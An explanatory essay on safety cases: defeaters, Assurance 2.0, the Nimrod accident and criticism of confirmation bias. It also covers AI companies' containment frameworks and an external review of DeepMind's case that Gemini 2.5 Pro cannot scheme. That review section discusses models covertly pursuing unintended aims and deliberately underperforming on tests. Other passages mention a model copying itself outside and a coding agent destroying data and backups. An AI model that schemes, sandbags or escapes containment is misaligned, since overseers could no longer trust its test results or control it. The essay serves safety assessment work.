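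The side claim is the easiest part to overlook and often the most doubtful. Here it leaves out voltage. Bloomfield and colleagues say they often omit side claims from their diagrams for brevity, but that a real application would have to state and justify them.

There are two kinds of defeater, or reason to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as a recording of an overloaded line after a similar loss. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the test bench having a faster link than the real site. Answering an undercutting defeater restores the original evidence but doesn't add any.

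Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is a stricter way to build and review such a case. Developers using it aim to be confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. They or their reviewers deal with individual defeaters and may also write a countercase, a full argument that the system is not safe. Developers attach probabilities only once the reasoning is sound, because a precise number is worthless if the argument behind it has a gap.

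The method also involves estimating how much more probable each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the claim is that the controller contains at least 999 of 1,000 losses on windy nights, and the rival possibility is that it works in calm weather but fails in 1 of 10 losses on windy nights. A run of 300 clean tests in calm weather is about equally probable either way, so it doesn't help decide between them. Thirty clean tests on simulated windy nights have a probability of at least 97 percent if the claim is true but only 4 percent if the rival is, so they favour the claim by a factor of about 23.

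### Nimrod and the criticism of safety cases

The most serious objection is that people who write an argument that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that confirms it. The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 Nimrod Review found that many of the people who worked on the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway because the type had flown for about 30 years. BAE Systems had handed over its part of the work with about 40 percent of the hazards still open and another 30 percent unclassified. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the accident as an example of a paperwork culture, in which employees write elaborate arguments and do little to make the system safe.

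Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, opposed basing US regulation on safety cases. In a later mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she put confirmation bias first among her reasons and said that reviewers suffer from it too. She also thought regulators would need an impractical amount of expertise to judge each argument separately, and she preferred prescriptive rules based on past experience. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown that producing an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible.

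Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that developers write them only at the end of a project, but they accept confirmation bias as a credible risk. A practitioner in the *NYTimes* discussion agreed about the bias but said it affects every form of regulation. He described a three-year railway project with 50 people, in which the safety case helped the team keep track of hazards as staff came and went. This is one participant's account of a successful project. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that teams who treat the safety case as paperwork produce "shelf-ware", often written after the fact, and argues that they need better practice more than new notations.

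In another reply in the mailing-list thread *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a participant accepted that safety-case regimes might more often lead people to conclude wrongly that a system is safe, but doubted that the cause should be called confirmation bias. The cause matters because a countercase might correct for bias but would do little for a regulator who lacks the staff to read it.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson calls this a bold statement in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. The comparison is weak evidence in any case, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any system of regulation.

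The Nimrod Review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand, not abolishing them. Prescriptive rules also have gaps, as the engine test without a fan cowl showed, and they depend on past experience that new technology doesn't have. But Leveson is right that people who write an argument are poor judges of its gaps. Boeing's trials for the 737 MAX seemed to confirm its assumptions about pilots partly because the trials left out the other alarms. Any organisation that relies on analysis should therefore pay someone else to look for flaws in it, and give that person enough time and data to find them.

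### What AI developers have shown

AI developers have begun to make similar arguments about their models, under harder conditions. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that traditional safety cases rely on fixed specifications and known ways to fail. AI developers, however, discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not control when the model changes, so the system it analysed may not be the one its customers are using.

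Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They use "containment" to mean information security that prevents people from stealing a model and the model from copying itself to outside systems. They scored how precisely each company defined its containment measures and, separately, whether it offered proof that the measures were sufficient.

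| Company | Measures precisely defined | Proof that they suffice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 90% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% |
| G42 | 50% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 25% |
| Cohere | 25% | 10% |
| Meta | 10% | 10% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% |

No company scored higher for proving that its measures would be enough than for defining them. Amazon scored best on proof because it verifies some of its measures with mathematical proofs, known as formal methods. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned 25 percent for testing theirs. To score above 50 percent, a company had to show, before its models became dangerous enough to need the planned measures, that those measures would be enough.

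These percentages are grades for documents, not probabilities that the security will hold. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more than it publishes, or less than it promises, and that their scores involve judgement. They work for SaferAI, which helped G42 write its policy. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they assessed. The table shows how little published proof an outsider could have used to check the claims, but for these reasons it doesn't show which company is most secure.

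A second review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), examined one argument in much more depth. Google DeepMind had claimed in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that its results on test tasks showed it lacked these abilities. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to look for gaps in this argument and found that important evidence was missing.

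- The case had no model of the system, so readers could not tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails.
- It covered "internal deployment" without saying which staff would use the model, for what purposes and under what oversight.
- It cited "threat modelling and examples" for the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but contained no formal threat modelling or worked examples.
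- It did not prove that the model had done its best on the tests instead of deliberately underperforming.
- DeepMind had listed defeaters of its own but neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the abilities on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in real use.

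Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind, and some of the missing documents may exist but be unpublished. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, but they held it to the standard for a deployment decision. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field, and they praise DeepMind for publishing the case. The two reviews are not fully independent, because Henry Papadatos of SaferAI worked on both. Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped create Assurance 2.0.

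The review is also a modest test of Assurance 2.0. Six people spent about four person-months on it and found specific gaps. The two who weighed the evidence by comparing probabilities found that the exercise made them think, but that the results were "not directly useful". They gave no numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. The calculation for the windy nights was easy only because the example included a single, precise alternative to the claim.

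### Installing a safeguard without claiming that it works

It is sometimes reasonable to act without waiting for proof. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends limiting the damage that an AI agent can do when it writes and runs software. In one incident Jarmak discusses, the same failure could reach both the live data and the data needed for recovery. Jarmak advises keeping the means of recovery out of reach of such a failure, and notes that a warning in the agent's instructions does not remove any of its abilities.

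The book draws on sources including 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners. But Jarmak admits that the strength of the evidence varies by topic and that results depend on the workload and the system. The suggested starting values for a new system are personal defaults rather than measured effects. In one section, Jarmak argues that engineers can adopt a control before anyone knows how common the problem is.

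A rough calculation shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose it costs $5,000 a year to keep backups where an agent cannot reach them, and losing the data and the backups together would cost $10 million. Even if the separation helped only half the time, it would pay for itself as long as such a loss would otherwise happen at least once in 1,000 years:

$10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = $5,000

The company doesn't need to know the true rate to decide that this is worth buying. But to tell customers that its agents cannot delete the backups, it would need someone to try deleting a test backup with the agent's own permissions and to look for indirect routes, such as a shared administrator password. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test while depending on credentials whose theft would also make recovery impossible.

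People easily slip from deciding to install a safeguard to claiming that it works. An operator might install one as a precaution, and a year later cite it as a reason to give an agent wider permissions or keep fewer generators in reserve. From then on the operator is relying on the safeguard to work, and needs evidence that it does. Similarly, installing the grid controller may be sensible even if nobody can prove that it would contain the loss of two stations, but the operator should not remove the backup relays without evidence that it would.

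### Wording that the evidence permits

The operator can avoid many of these disputes by stating in each claim what kind of evidence supports it. A claim that a past failure would have been contained should use the wording for simulations and include the event, the one action changed in the simulation, and the range of results. The figures below are invented.

| Evidence | What the operator may say | What it may not conclude from this alone |
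| --- | --- | --- |
| Design documents and calculations, checked against the installed equipment | "Version 3.2 is **designed to contain** a loss of 1,200 megawatts if at least 10,000 megawatts of generators are running with an inertia constant of at least 4 seconds." | That it does contain such losses |
| Runs of a model with a stated range of validation | "Version 3.2 **contained** 2,995 of 2,995 losses **in simulation**. We have validated the model for frequency dips of up to 0.55 hertz." | A failure rate in service, unless the simulated losses match real ones and the model is valid for all of them |
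| Tests of the real controller connected to a simulated grid | "The controller and one backup relay **contained** 40 of 40 simulated losses **in hardware tests**, with link delays of up to 0.2 seconds." | How it copes with longer delays, or with anything the simulated grid leaves out |
| Recordings of real events that cover the whole boundary | "The region has lost a station twice **in service**. The controller acted both times, and **both failures were contained**." | That it will contain the next loss, or that the failures would have escaped without it |
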